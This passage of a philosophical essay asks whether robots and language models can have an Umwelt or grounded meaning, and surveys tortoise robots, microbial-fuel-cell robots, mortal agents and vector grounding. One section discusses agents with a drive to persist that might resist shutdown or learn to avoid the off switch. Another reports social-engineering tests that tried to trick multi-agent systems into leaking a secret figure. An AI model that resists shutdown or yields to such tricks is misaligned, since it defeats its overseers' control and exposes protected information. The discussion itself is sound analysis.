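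Jonas overstated the contrast between organisms and machines, because an organism doesn't always have to keep going. Tardigrades, which are tiny animals, can dry out, go for years without any detectable metabolism, and then revive in water. But a tardigrade builds its body out of what it eats before it dries out and must do so again once it revives, whereas Walter's robot tortoises never built their bodies out of what they took in, even when fully charged.

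### A network that changes its own connections

Ross Ashby, who belonged to the same cybernetics dining club as Walter, was interested in machines that keep themselves in balance. He built the Homeostat, an electromagnetic device with four units that he could connect in different ways. If a critical variable in a unit left its permitted range, the unit changed its own settings until the variable returned to that range.

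Ezequiel Di Paolo, who later proposed adaptivity as a condition for meaning, applied Ashby's principle to a simulated robot. As Di Paolo explains in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, each neuron in the robot's control network had a range within which its activity was supposed to stay. When the activity left this range, the neuron's connections began to change. In outline, the change in the strength *w* of a connection is

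Δ*w* = *p*(*a*) · *h*,

where *a* is the neuron's activity, *h* is a learning term that depends on the neurons at both ends of the connection, and *p* is zero as long as *a* stays within the range. If the range were 0.2 to 0.8, for example, a neuron at 0.5 would leave its connections alone, while one at 0.95 would start to change them.

Di Paolo evolved these robots to approach a series of lights, and also scored them on how well their neurons stayed within range. According to Di Paolo's later summary (2006), they evolved only with normal vision. He then swapped their left and right sensors. At first the robots could no longer find the lights, and in most cases this pushed neurons out of range and changed their connections. After failing for a long time, the robots approached the lights again. They also recovered from drastic changes in how strongly their sensors and motors responded.

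Restoring the neurons' balance also restored light-seeking, even though the rule doesn't mention light. This is probably because evolution had favoured both together, and so produced networks that were in balance mainly while the robot was approaching a light. But if the neurons stay in range after the sensors are reversed, the rule does nothing and the robot keeps missing the lights.

People wearing goggles that swap left and right also blunder at first and then learn to cope. They have good reason to learn, since they bump into doors and spill drinks. The simulated robot gained nothing by reaching a light, and a neuron at 0.95 suffered no damage. Unlike the tortoise's circuit, the robot could register a disturbance and keep changing until the disturbance ended, but Di Paolo had decided what counted as a disturbance. The robot therefore had only the weaker, designer-set form of adaptivity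 that Froese and Ziemke thought insufficient.

### Signals from inside the body

An animal's most important limits are on things like temperature and blood sugar. In *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, Stapleton argues that the bodily processes behind these limits are part of cognition, and that an artificial system would need counterparts to them to be cognitive in the way people are.

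Part of the argument concerns interoception, the sense of the body's own condition. Stapleton draws on a model of perception by Lisa Feldman Barrett and Moshe Bar. When someone sees an object, the brain first makes a quick guess at the gist of the scene. It then fills in the details from past experience, including how the body responded to similar things, and keeps correcting its predictions until they match the sensory input. Information about the body feeds into this process throughout. On this model, thirst influences how a glass of water looks from the start, so a thirsty person doesn't first see it as neutral and then judge it desirable.

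Stapleton thinks this explains where a system's values and motivation come from, which accounts like Clark's leave out. But she recognises the obvious objection that if bodily signals affect thought only through the brain, a program could include the same signals without having a body. She answers that in evolved systems it may be impossible to separate what a process does from the material that does it.

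Stapleton supports this with two experiments. In one, Tom Smith and colleagues evolved control networks for robots that had to find a white triangle and avoid a white square. Some networks included a simulated gas, modelled on the nitric oxide that carries signals in brains, which spread through the network and altered how nearby units responded. Both kinds of network solved the task, using timing mechanisms that did equivalent jobs, but the networks with gas consistently evolved a solution in fewer generations. Stapleton concludes that describing what the finished networks do leaves out what made one kind more adaptable.

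Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to set the switches in a chip's array of logic gates, and he tested each configuration on the chip itself. The evolved circuit exploited physical properties of the chip instead of using the gates for logic. Some cells had no connection to the main part of the circuit, yet disabling them ruined its performance.

The gas experiment is weak evidence that a physical body is needed, because the gas existed only as numbers in a program. It suggests that a control network can benefit from a slower, more diffuse kind of signal, which a functionalist can simply add. The chip is better evidence, since nobody could have moved the circuit to other hardware by copying its logic, but Stapleton accepts that different materials could in principle serve the same function if they matched the originals in enough detail. She also avoids relying on self-production. Her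 argument therefore gives engineers a reason to build robots with rich internal bodily processes, but a robot's internal signals can indicate that it is doing badly only if things can go well or badly for the robot itself.

### Robots that run on flies

According to Holland, two working replicas of Walter's tortoises were built at the University of the West of England in Bristol in 1996. Researchers there also worked on robots that got their electricity from food. The robots used microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria digest food in one compartment and pass some of the released electrons to an electrode. The electrons flow through the robot's circuits to a second electrode, where they combine with oxygen and with protons from the first compartment.

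In *Imitating metabolism*, Ieropoulos and Greenman showed that a fuel cell could supply enough power for a mobile robot to approach light in pulses. The robot's successor, EcoBot-II, used bacteria from sewage sludge, took its oxygen from the air and could run on dead flies or rotten fruit. In *EcoBot-II*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues report that it could sense, process information, communicate and move, and they call the arrangement "a primitive form of artificial symbiosis". Ieropoulos (2009) describes the early EcoBots as a "robot symbiot", part engineered artefact and part biological system.

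The bacteria in EcoBot-II have needs. They die if nobody feeds them, and no designer decided that they should. But when they die, the robot just stops, and someone can restart it with fresh sludge. Cows also depend on microbes to digest their food, but a cow has needs of its own because it builds its body from what the microbes release. EcoBot-II used its electricity to run its motors and electronics, not to build or renew them.

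A robot and its bacteria would depend on each other more closely if the robot found its own food. In *Towards Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots*, Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2016) designed a soft mouth and an artificial stomach so that robots in water could feed on organic matter around them. The bacteria in the stomach would power the robot's movements, which would bring the bacteria food. This makes it more reasonable to treat robot and bacteria as one system with needs of its own. However, the bacteria rebuild only themselves, so the robot still could not repair a worn mouth.

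Ziemke worked on such robots too. In *Microbial fuel cell driven behavioral dynamics in robot simulations*, Montebelli, Lowe, Ziemke and colleagues, including members of the EcoBot team, ran a simulated robot on a realistic model of a microbial fuel cell. Montebelli, Lowe and Ziemke pursued the idea in a 2013 paper on "metabolic robotics", treating a robot with living bacteria on board as a model of embodied cognition.

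Their approach is useful because a bodily process that changes slowly can affect what a robot does at each moment. Suppose a robot has only fixed reflexes, whose strength depends on how much energy is left. It may wander when it has plenty of energy and turn towards food as the supply drains. Its response to the same sensor reading then depends on what has happened over the past hour, even though its control network has no memory. The simulation can't show whether such a robot has first-hand meaning, because it contains no real bacteria that could die when the energy variable reaches zero.

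### Robots that grow by taking in parts

In *Robot metabolism* (2025), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues tackled the problem that robots' bodies hardly grow or heal. Their group included Hod Lipson, who had evolved printed robots with Jordan Pollack 25 years earlier. The new robots consist of identical bars that can lengthen and shorten and that join together with magnets at their ends. A robot can add loose bars to its body, take bars from other robots and shed broken ones. In one demonstration, a robot shaped like a tetrahedron picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill.

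Attaching bars is closer to metabolism than recharging a battery is, because the bars become part of the robot's body. But a bacterium makes its own molecules out of sugar, whereas the robot attaches a finished bar that already contains a motor. The difference is partly one of degree, since people can't make vitamin C and must get it ready-made. Still, people make most of the molecules in their bodies, while the robot makes none of its bars.

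The robot also has little to lose, because it simply stays the same size if it finds no more bars. If every bar wore out within a day, the robot would fall apart unless it kept finding replacements. It still wouldn't be autopoietic, because a factory would make the bars, but its continued existence would depend on what it did. Someone who thinks that first-hand meaning requires self-production would have to explain why bars could not matter to this robot. Jonas's argument seems to require only that the robot must keep replacing its parts, while Maturana and Varela's definition also requires it to produce them.

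### Machines made to be vulnerable

Engineers usually try to make robots sturdy, but in 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building them from soft materials, with sensors throughout, so that they could register damage to their bodies and act to limit it. They hoped that a robot that had to regulate its own condition might acquire something like feelings and a reason to care about what it did.

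Damasio also helped develop related ideas for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, start from the fact that an embodied agent is part of its environment. They call an agent *sensitive* to something that can directly change its sensors, its actuators or the policy by which it chooses actions. For example, a cleaning robot is sensitive to dust if dust can blur its camera. The robot is also *vulnerable* if a blurred camera makes it more likely to fall down the stairs and end up unable to act.

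Lying there helplessly is a *terminal state*, one the agent can't leave whatever it does. An agent that has to contend with such states is *mortal*. Its *integrity* is its ability to avoid them, and its *health* is the likelihood that it will keep this ability over a given period.

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a mortal agent needs to keep its options open. They express this through *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence its future. In the simplest case, where each action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A robot that can get to any of eight rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits. If it is stuck at the bottom of the stairs, it can reach only the state it is already in, so its empowerment is zero.

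These definitions are clear, but machines can meet them easily. Dirt on the photocell could stop one of Walter's tortoises from finding its hutch, and with a flat battery it could do nothing to help itself, so by these definitions it was vulnerable and mortal. Christov-Moore and colleagues anticipate the objection that a person could recharge it, and reply that a state is terminal if the agent itself can't get out of it. That is reasonable, since people didn't stop needing food when others learned to revive a stopped heart. But mortality in this sense is only the loss of the ability to act, whereas a dead bacterium also loses the processes that made it a bacterium.

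Mortality doesn't give an agent a drive to survive, either. A toy car is mortal in the sense that it runs until its battery is flat, but it does nothing to prevent that. Christov-Moore and colleagues write that an embodied agent's fundamental drive is to persist, and trace this to the self-production of living things. In a robot or simulation that doesn't produce itself, the drive has to come from somewhere else. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, for instance, a programmer chooses a setpoint for an internal variable and rewards the agent for getting closer to it. If the setpoint for energy is 100 and the agent goes from 60 to 70 by eating, a simple version of the rule gives it a reward of 10. With a setpoint of 50, the same meal would give it a reward of −10.

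The table compares these machines with a bacterium.

| System | Who or what set the limit? | What is lost when the system crosses it? | Does it produce its own parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's tortoise | The design of its circuit and battery | Movement, until someone recharges it | No |
| Di Paolo's simulated robot | The experimenter | Nothing; its connections start to change | No, though it changes its connections |
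| EcoBot-II | The bacteria's own chemistry; for the robot, its builders | The bacteria; the robot only stops | Only the bacteria do |
| Wyder and colleagues' robots | Their builders | The chance to grow or replace a part | No, it attaches finished parts |
| A mortal agent in a simulation | The programmer | The ability to act, until someone restarts the program | Not required |
| Bacterium | Its own chemistry | The bacterium itself | Yes |

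Christov-Moore and colleagues expect vulnerability to give agents a stake in their own survival, and think it can also lead them to care for others, because an agent that depends on others keeps more options open by protecting them. They propose ways to test this, such as simulated sensors that degrade with wear, but report no experiment of their own.

The experiments they cite only partly support the idea. Some agents that maximise the variety of their possible future paths go straight to food when their energy is low and explore when it isn't, although they get no reward for surviving. A dead agent has no further paths, so avoiding death follows from the aim they were given. In another experiment, an agent gave up some freedom of movement so that a "pet" could move about more, but only when the researchers had included the pet's states among those whose variety it was set to maximise.

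A further study used pairs of agents that each had to keep their internal variables in balance to survive. Agents that could only see their partner's condition did not help. Agents helped only when the researchers also included the partner's distance from its setpoint in the agent's own drive. A need to survive was therefore not enough to produce care in these agents, even though both partners were vulnerable in the same way.

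Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They suggest that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may be easier to correct because they share some of our priorities. The experiments with pairs give little reason to rely on this, since a shared need to survive did not make the agents take each other's side. The risk of resistance doesn't depend on whether the agent has needs in Ziemke's sense. A program that scores highly by staying switched on could learn to avoid the off switch even if being switched off did it no harm.

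## Must an Umwelt be experienced, and could an observer tell?

A robot that produced its own parts and fell apart whenever it ran short of materials would have needs, and some features of its surroundings would affect whether it met them. It might still experience nothing. Whether it would have an Umwelt depends on whether the word covers only what a system can sense and do, or also what sensing and acting are like for the system.

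In *Mind After Uexküll*, Feiten (2020) distinguishes a thin and a full use of "Umwelt". In the thin use, an Umwelt is the part of the physical surroundings that an organism's body lets it perceive and act on. A physiologist can work this out from outside by studying the organism's senses and limbs. In the full use, an Umwelt is the world as an individual organism experiences it. Feiten argues that Uexküll's whole project depends on the full use, although most later authors have adopted the thin one.

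Only some of Uexküll's explanations require a subject with experiences. In the *Foray* he connected the semicircular canals of the inner ear with the three dimensions in which people move, which one could check by examining the ear and watching how people find their way around. In an earlier book, from 1913, he used the same canals to explain why people experience objects as located in space at all, and that explanation does require such a subject.

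Daniel Dennett used "Umwelt" in the thin sense when he compared an animal's Umwelt to the situations that a bank of elevators has to tell apart. Feiten objects that Uexküll developed the concept to attack the comparison between animals and machines. That is a fair complaint about Dennett's use of Uexküll, but it doesn't show that the comparison is wrong. Andy Clark distinguishes more explicitly between having an Umwelt and experiencing a world, and he thinks a simple robot could properly have an Umwelt without experiencing any world.

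Feiten also argues that one can't get from the thin sense to the full one by selecting parts of the physical world, because if that world contains no meaning, neither does any part of it. This is less convincing if "meaning" includes usefulness. A rock in a stream isn't a stepping stone in itself, but it is one for a child whose legs are long enough to reach it. The argument works better for experience, because one can't learn what ultraviolet looks like to a bee from a list of the wavelengths its eye responds to.

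Even a person's Umwelt can include something in the thin sense but not in the full one. Brooks, in *What Is It Like to Be a Robot?*, recounts the case of a woman known as DF, who suffered brain damage from carbon monoxide in 1988. She felt almost blind and no longer experienced the shapes of things. Yet she could post a letter through a slot set at various angles, though she could not describe the angle or indicate it by pointing. The angle guided her hand but she did not experience it, so it belonged to her Umwelt only in the thin sense. A working functional circle is therefore not enough for experience of the cue that drives it, even in a living being.

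It is less clear whether the angle had first-hand meaning for DF. She wanted to post the letter and her success depended on the angle, so one could say that it mattered to her without being felt. Ziemke and Sharkey's case against robots doesn't depend on the answer, because a robot with no needs fails their test either way. The answer would matter for the self-producing robot, because if meaning has to be felt, having needs wouldn't be enough for anything to have meaning for the robot.

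### Thin worlds for machines

Brooks had the thin sense in mind when he wrote that every kind of robot would have its own perceptual world. In the later essay he says he prefers *Merkwelt* to *Umwelt* because it lets him discuss what a creature can sense without getting too involved in questions about consciousness.

Brooks's example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by iRobot, which he co-founded. The early models could register a bump, a drop in the floor, certain infrared beams, the state of the battery and a full dirt bin. If a drive wheel failed, the robot carried on, driving in a circle. Later models detected when a rug's tassels had jammed the brushes and reversed the brushes to get free, but didn't avoid the tassels next time. Brooks was "pretty sure" that no robot built so far had any subjective experience.

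Soma and Herstad, in *Turning Away from an Anthropocentric View on Robotics*, make a similar inventory for a robotic lawnmower that its owners call Roberto. A cable around the edge of the lawn marks the area it should mow, and another leads to its charging station. Roberto also detects collisions, stops its knives when someone lifts it, and tracks the time and its battery level. Soma and Herstad count five perceptual cues.

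They then describe the garden in terms of those cues. A garden chair, a tree and a person's foot are all the same "crash-object" to Roberto, and only at the moment of collision. The cable to the charging station is always there, but it serves as a cue only when Roberto is travelling to or from the station. They describe the lawn as empty the rest of the time.

This description explains two of Roberto's failures. In late summer, apples that fall on the grass don't set off the crash sensor, so Roberto drives over them, its knives jam and it switches off. It also gets stuck on a small hill when the grass is wet. In both cases, someone has to rescue it. Soma and Herstad contrast this with Uexküll's principle that every animal fits its own world completely.

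The contrast is weaker than it looks, since moths fly into candles. A clearer difference, which Soma and Herstad also mention, is that people built Roberto to serve a human need. They say plainly that robots are not subjects and that words such as "perceive" are only metaphors when applied to them. Their inventory can still help a designer see that the mower needs some way to detect apples.

Bentley, Lim and Ishikawa (2025), in *Situating AI Agents in their World*, apply the idea to software agents that use a language model to carry out tasks. In many systems, these agents share one conversation and can read all of it. Bentley and colleagues instead gave each group of agents its own "aspect", a version of the shared information containing only what that group should see. They compare this with a dog, a human and an insect perceiving different things in the same place.

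They tested the design on an invented report about a pandemic with a 100% mortality rate. One set of agents rewrote the report for five audiences, following written rules about what each audience could know. The version for the general public was reassuring and left out the mortality rate. The researchers then tried to trick the public's agent into revealing the rate. For comparison, they built a second system with AutoGen, a common toolkit. The agents in this system shared information and had instructions to keep it from the wrong people. Both systems used the language model GPT-4o, and the researchers ran each test 30 times.

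| Trick | Rate kept secret, separate aspects | Rate kept secret, AutoGen system |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to disclose the rate to medical staff | 100% | 63% |
| Claiming that the information was no longer classified | 100% | 37% |
| Claiming that the rules now allowed disclosure to the public | 100% | 17% |

In another test, the medical staff's agent asked to change the longest incubation period from seven days to ten. The system updated the original report and the appropriate versions in every run, and it refused the same request from the public's side. The AutoGen agents often updated only some versions, and one leaked the new figure to the public.

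The perfect score in the first test isn't surprising, because an agent can't reveal a number it has never received. That makes the design attractive for security, but the design needs little of Uexküll's idea. On his account, an animal's own activity produces its Umwelt. Here, an agent that has read the whole report writes a shorter version for the others, following rules that people chose. Bentley and colleagues use the comparison with animals to control who knows what, and their results don't depend on whether the agents experience anything.

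### Emmeche's answer

Claus Emmeche was asking about the full sense in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, where he defines an Umwelt as an experienced world. He sets out the case for saying yes roughly as follows:

1. All it takes to have an Umwelt is the right kind of circular connection between sensors and motors.
2. Even simple robots, such as Walter's tortoises, have such a connection.
3. Therefore they have an Umwelt, and there is something it is like to be one of them.

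Those who deny that a robot has an Umwelt accept that it contains a loop of causes and effects, but they argue that an Umwelt needs a subject that is already active, and that only living things are subjects. Emmeche admits that a critic could fairly say this argument restates the intuition it is meant to support.

Emmeche objects that the argument for yes would also apply to the governor of a steam engine. When the flywheel speeds up, the governor reduces the supply of fuel, which slows the flywheel down again. This is also a loop of sensing and acting, but Emmeche finds it absurd to suppose that the governor experiences a world. A determined supporter of the argument could accept that it does. DF's case is stronger evidence against the first premise, because her loop worked without the experience.

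Emmeche's own account comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that signs can have a felt quality, such as a feeling of red. For Emmeche, an animal's Umwelt consists partly of these felt signs. He doubts that a device designed by people could have them, but says that this depends on the device's materials and organisation. He sees no good reason to rule out felt signs in a machine with the flexibility of living tissue, where signs could influence one another and organise themselves. The machine would have an Umwelt only if its felt signs also came together in a single, coherent experience. He therefore concludes that the robots of 2001 had no Umwelt but leaves the question open for later ones, a position close to Ziemke's.

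The two differ about simple organisms. Following Thure von Uexküll, Emmeche says that single-celled creatures such as protozoa have no nervous system and no genuine Umwelt, only a simpler loop. The same presumably applies to bacteria, so if Emmeche is right, a system can meet the requirement in the argument from life without having an experienced world.

Emmeche also explains why we can't infer a robot's experience from its behaviour alone. Nobody has direct access to another creature's Umwelt. Each of us knows that we have experiences, and we infer that a dog does too because it resembles us and because its brain and ours descend from the same ancestral organ. Emmeche argues that neither reason applies to a robot, since he denies that we are machines and robots share no ancestry with us. A functionalist would insist that we are machines, but the point about ancestry would still hold.

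According to Brooks, the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a flatworm that lived about 600 million years ago and had perhaps a couple of thousand neurons. He thinks it was probably no more than insect-like, and that insects seem to have no subjective experience. Shared ancestry therefore gives only weak support to the idea that octopuses have experiences. People who believe they do rely heavily on behaviour. Some octopuses squirt water at particular people, and an injured octopus protects its wound, whereas a badly injured insect carries on as if nothing had happened.

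Behaviour that counts as evidence of experience in an octopus may not count in a robot. An engineer could have programmed a robot to shield a dented panel because this looks like pain, whereas nobody designed the octopus's behaviour to look that way. The origin of a behaviour can thus affect what an observer may conclude from it, even if a system's origin makes no difference to whether it has experiences.

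Emmeche suggests that perhaps only a system with an experienced Umwelt can move as gracefully as the higher animals do, which would give behaviour a larger role. He calls this unproven and "maybe in principle unverifiable". If a robot learned to move like a cat, some people would conclude that it had an Umwelt and others that the suggestion was false, and watching it move for longer wouldn't show who was right.

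### Seth's case for life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has more recently defended the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them (*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, 2025). He distinguishes consciousness, which is about whether being a system feels like anything, from intelligence, which is about what the system can do.

Seth first questions the assumption that the right computation would be enough for consciousness. A computer can simulate a rainstorm in great detail without anything getting wet, but a computer that plays chess is really playing chess. So simulating a brain would produce consciousness only if consciousness is itself a form of computation, which is the point in dispute. The comparison with rain can't settle it, but it does put the burden of proof on those who think a simulation would be enough.

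He then argues that it is hard to separate what a brain does from what it is made of. The same program can run on different computers, but a neuron has to keep itself alive, and this affects how it signals. Some of its electrical pulses may serve to stop harmful chemicals from building up. An artificial neuron would have no such chemicals, so it would either not produce those pulses or produce them for another reason. This makes it doubtful that engineers could replace neurons one by one without changing anything, but it doesn't show that the pulses' role in protecting the cell contributes to experience.

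Seth connects experience with staying alive through predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses the causes of its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when they fail. In vision, the brain mostly guesses what is out there. It also guesses the state of the body, such as its temperature or blood pressure, and uses these guesses to keep the body within safe limits. Seth thinks emotions feel good or bad because they come from these guesses about the body. He traces the need for regulation down to the self-production of single cells.

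Seth thus addresses why being alive might feel like something, which Froese and Ziemke's account does not. But a computer program can also predict a variable and keep it within limits. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. The objection is strongest against prediction and weakest against self-production, which no computer or robot has yet achieved.

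Seth's case therefore depends mainly on self-production, and he uses prediction to argue that self-production matters for experience. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a biological view of consciousness but thinks Seth's ambitious use of predictive processing is probably a mistake. If Godfrey-Smith is right, supporters of the biological view need a different explanation of how a cell's upkeep could matter to what an animal feels.

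Seth thinks a conscious machine is unlikely to come from current kinds of AI, but more likely if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. He doesn't claim to have shown that a conscious machine is impossible. Ziemke took a similar position on meaning in 2002.

### What people see in a robot

Ziemke's later work, including papers from 2020 and 2023, deals with how people ascribe beliefs and goals to robots. Sharkey and Ziemke had already used the example of Clever Hans to warn against reading too much into a machine's behaviour. But people who share a road or a garden with robots need to predict what the robots will do, and thinking of a robot as wanting to get back to its charger often helps them do so.

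Even a very simple machine can prompt such descriptions. Braitenberg imagined a vehicle with two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back. More light on a sensor makes the motor connected to it run faster. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, a lamp on the right speeds up the right motor and the vehicle turns left, away from the lamp. Braitenberg says that it fears the light. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and eventually hits it, which looks more like an attack. Swapping two wires changes the emotion that an onlooker sees, although the builder knows that the vehicle contains only sensors, motors and wires.

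Seth describes several biases that encourage such judgements. People tend to project human qualities onto other things, and they more readily attribute emotions to things with faces. They also see language as part of what makes humans special, so a machine that talks well seems likely to be conscious too. Seth points out that even saying a language model "hallucinates" when it makes false statements suggests that it has experiences. He prefers "confabulates", which refers to making things up without realising it.

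Ascribing beliefs to a robot is harder when its senses are unlike ours. Suppose Roberto is mowing near a flower bed and turns round when it reaches the cable. A visitor who doesn't notice the cable may conclude that Roberto has seen the flowers. But if someone plants tulips inside the area the cable encloses, Roberto will mow them down. The visitor may also expect Roberto to steer round a bright red apple, which it doesn't detect. To predict Roberto well, the visitor has to remember that it responds to the cable and not to the flowers or the apple, which people notice more easily.

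An observer can usually assume that a person facing an apple in good light knows it is there. The same assumption isn't safe for a robot with a camera, because its program may not be able to recognise apples. The robot's builders can judge this better than an outside observer. Brooks points out that they know which sensors it has and can, in theory, trace every signal through its wiring and code. He adds that some AI techniques make this harder because they make it less clear how the robot interprets its signals.

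To measure how well people manage this, researchers could show volunteers films of Roberto approaching an apple, a chair and the cable, and ask each time what it will do next and why. Beforehand, some volunteers could read a list of its sensors, while others watched it mow for ten minutes. The answers would show whether people assume that a robot sees what they see, and whether reading or watching better corrects that mistake. This would help designers make robots that people can predict.

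The volunteers might all agree that Roberto knows where the cable is. They would probably say the same if the film were a cartoon, with no real mower, sensors or cable, so their agreement is evidence about how people explain movement. Even perfect predictions would show only that the volunteers had worked out Roberto's Umwelt in the thin sense, which its builders already knew. Seth holds that whether something is conscious is a matter of fact that social consensus cannot decide.

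## What language models and data-trained robots show

The robots Ziemke and Sharkey wrote about in 2001 each learned a narrow task, such as keeping clear of boxes. Large language models have no bodies, but they have since learned from huge collections of text to hold conversations and write computer programs, and engineers now build robot controllers on top of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether these models understand what they read and write.

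A language model learns by predicting text. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. It uses these vectors to calculate how probable each token is to come next. During training, a program compares this prediction with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the model's connections to make that token more probable. Words that people use in similar contexts, such as "horse" and "pony", end up with similar vectors. But the model has no contact with horses, so it seems to be in the same position as the learner Harnad imagined, who has only a dictionary to learn from.

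Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty with a thought experiment in 2020. Two people on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Its answers may look sensible, but it does not know that some of the signals stand for coconuts.

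Bender and Koller expected their imaginary octopus to reveal its lack of understanding when someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they imagine an octopus that nobody ever detects. The argument then rests only on the intuition that the octopus's messages would still mean nothing to it.

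### Text written by people with bodies

Like the octopus, a language model learns from people who know what coconuts are. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothesis that Taniguchi and colleagues developed from this fact. They propose that language models inherit indirect grounding because text encodes the pooled sensory and bodily experience of the people who produced it.

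Text carries some of the world's structure. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened. In an experiment that *The Vector Grounding Problem* discusses, Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 some colour names with the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour. They then asked for the amounts for other colour names, and the model did well. It had probably already learned something about which colours are alike from the way people write about them.

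Mollo and Millière don't think such a match is enough for a model's states to be about colours, because one can find matching patterns almost anywhere. The numbers on a row of twelve houses match the order of the months without being about months.

Ziemke could accept the hypothesis about pooled experience, since the people who wrote the text have living bodies with the right kind of past. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that any grounding available to a language model comes from people, so the models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it. On this account, they can't add to the meaning of human language, and they take away from it when they make things up.

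This would describe a photocopier well, but Mollo and Millière point out that language models mostly write sentences nobody has written before, so no author's intention could explain what they mean. However, a pocket calculator also displays results that nobody has worked out before, and its "12" still depends on people for its meaning. To show that a model has meaning of its own, one has to look at what goes on inside it and how it came to be that way.

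### How training might ground a model

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, whose final version appeared in February 2026, Mollo and Millière argue that some of a language model's internal states are about things outside language, regardless of how its users interpret them. They don't claim that language models understand anything or have minds.

They distinguish several uses of the word "grounding" and think only one matters here, the link between a representation and the thing it represents. Harnad wanted to connect the word "horse" to inner copies of what the senses register. Mollo and Millière object that this connects one representation to another, and that one then has to ask what makes the inner copy about horses. Their own account sets two conditions:

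1. One of the system's internal states must carry information about the outside world, even if many causes lie in between.
2. Evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière think text is enough for the first condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it, and a language model adds one more link to this chain of reports. The comparison is partly fair, but people learn about uranium through words like "metal" and "heavy", which they already connect to things they have handled, whereas a language model depends on other people's reports for everything. Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this difference is substantial.

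For the second condition, Mollo and Millière draw on theories like Millikan's, in which a state's function depends on what it was selected for. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. Suppose judges choose "Canberra" over "Sydney" as the more accurate answer to a question about Australia's capital. Training then makes "Canberra" more probable and "Sydney" less so. Mollo and Millière argue that internal states survive this training because they help the model give true answers, and that these states thereby acquire the function of tracking how things are. If the model later answers "Sydney", one of these states has failed to perform that function.

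Jumbly Grindrod objected that it would be odd if such a minor procedure made the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since it isn't the main reason language models are so impressive. Mollo and Millière replied that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether its internal states are about anything. Simple organisms can have such states, and a complex system might produce impressive output without them.

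More tentatively, Mollo and Millière suggest that learning to predict text is sometimes enough. Othello is a board game in which players capture each other's discs by flipping them. Researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves and found that its internal activity encoded which squares were empty and which belonged to each player. When the researchers altered this activity as if one disc had changed owners, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The network was therefore using its record of the board to predict moves. Mollo and Millière admit that Othello, with its fixed rules and few kinds of objects, is a much easier case than ordinary conversation.

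Because their account depends on history, it has a version of Swampman. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting values exactly match a trained model's. Both would give the same answers, but only the trained model's states would be about anything. The untrained model could acquire grounding fairly quickly through some further training.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that this is the wrong kind of history. Theories like Millikan's became credible by explaining animals. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the success of its fly detector depends directly on flies. Training preserves a language model's states if its answers satisfy human judges, so Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world is borrowed from those judges.

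The example of Australia supports this objection. If the judges all believed that Sydney was the capital, training would favour the states that produced the answer "Sydney". The procedure selects for truth only as far as the judges know it. However, developers also train models by running the programs the models write and rewarding those that work, and whether a program works doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. People still choose the task, as they did when they scored robots on reaching paper triangles, so it remains doubtful whether a function acquired this way is independent of human intentions.

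Cojocariu holds that grounding starts before language. A cat stalking a mouse is closely connected to the mouse without words. A child has usually met some cats before learning what to call them, so the word attaches to something the child already has. Cojocariu's view is close to Ziemke's, but it goes further than a reply to Mollo and Millière needs to, because they don't claim that language models have experiences.

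Even if they are right about Canberra, a model could have states that are true or false without anything being good or bad for it. Running out of food, by contrast, is bad for bacteria, but it is hard to say what they believe. In their 2026 summary, Mollo and Millière also suggest that the contents of a model's states may not correspond to human concepts at all, because its training is so unlike a human life. Uexküll said something similar about animals, but he was talking about what things mean to them.

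### Rating the smell of a flower

If text carries its authors' experience, how much of that experience can a language model learn from it? Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and language models rated about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM and Gemini from Google. Each model received nearly the same instructions as the people and rated all the words four times.

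The ratings used 18 scales. Seven measured properties not directly connected with the senses or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine what it refers to. Six measured how strongly people experience something through a particular sense, including the sense of the inside of the body. The last five measured how much they experience it through actions of a body part, such as the hand or the torso.

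Xu and colleagues measured agreement using a correlation that is 1 if two sets of ratings put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. When they averaged the ratings, the correlation between models and people was above 0.5 for most of the first seven scales. It was significantly lower for the senses and for movement. They also checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with each other. The table shows how often they found no evidence that the model did worse.

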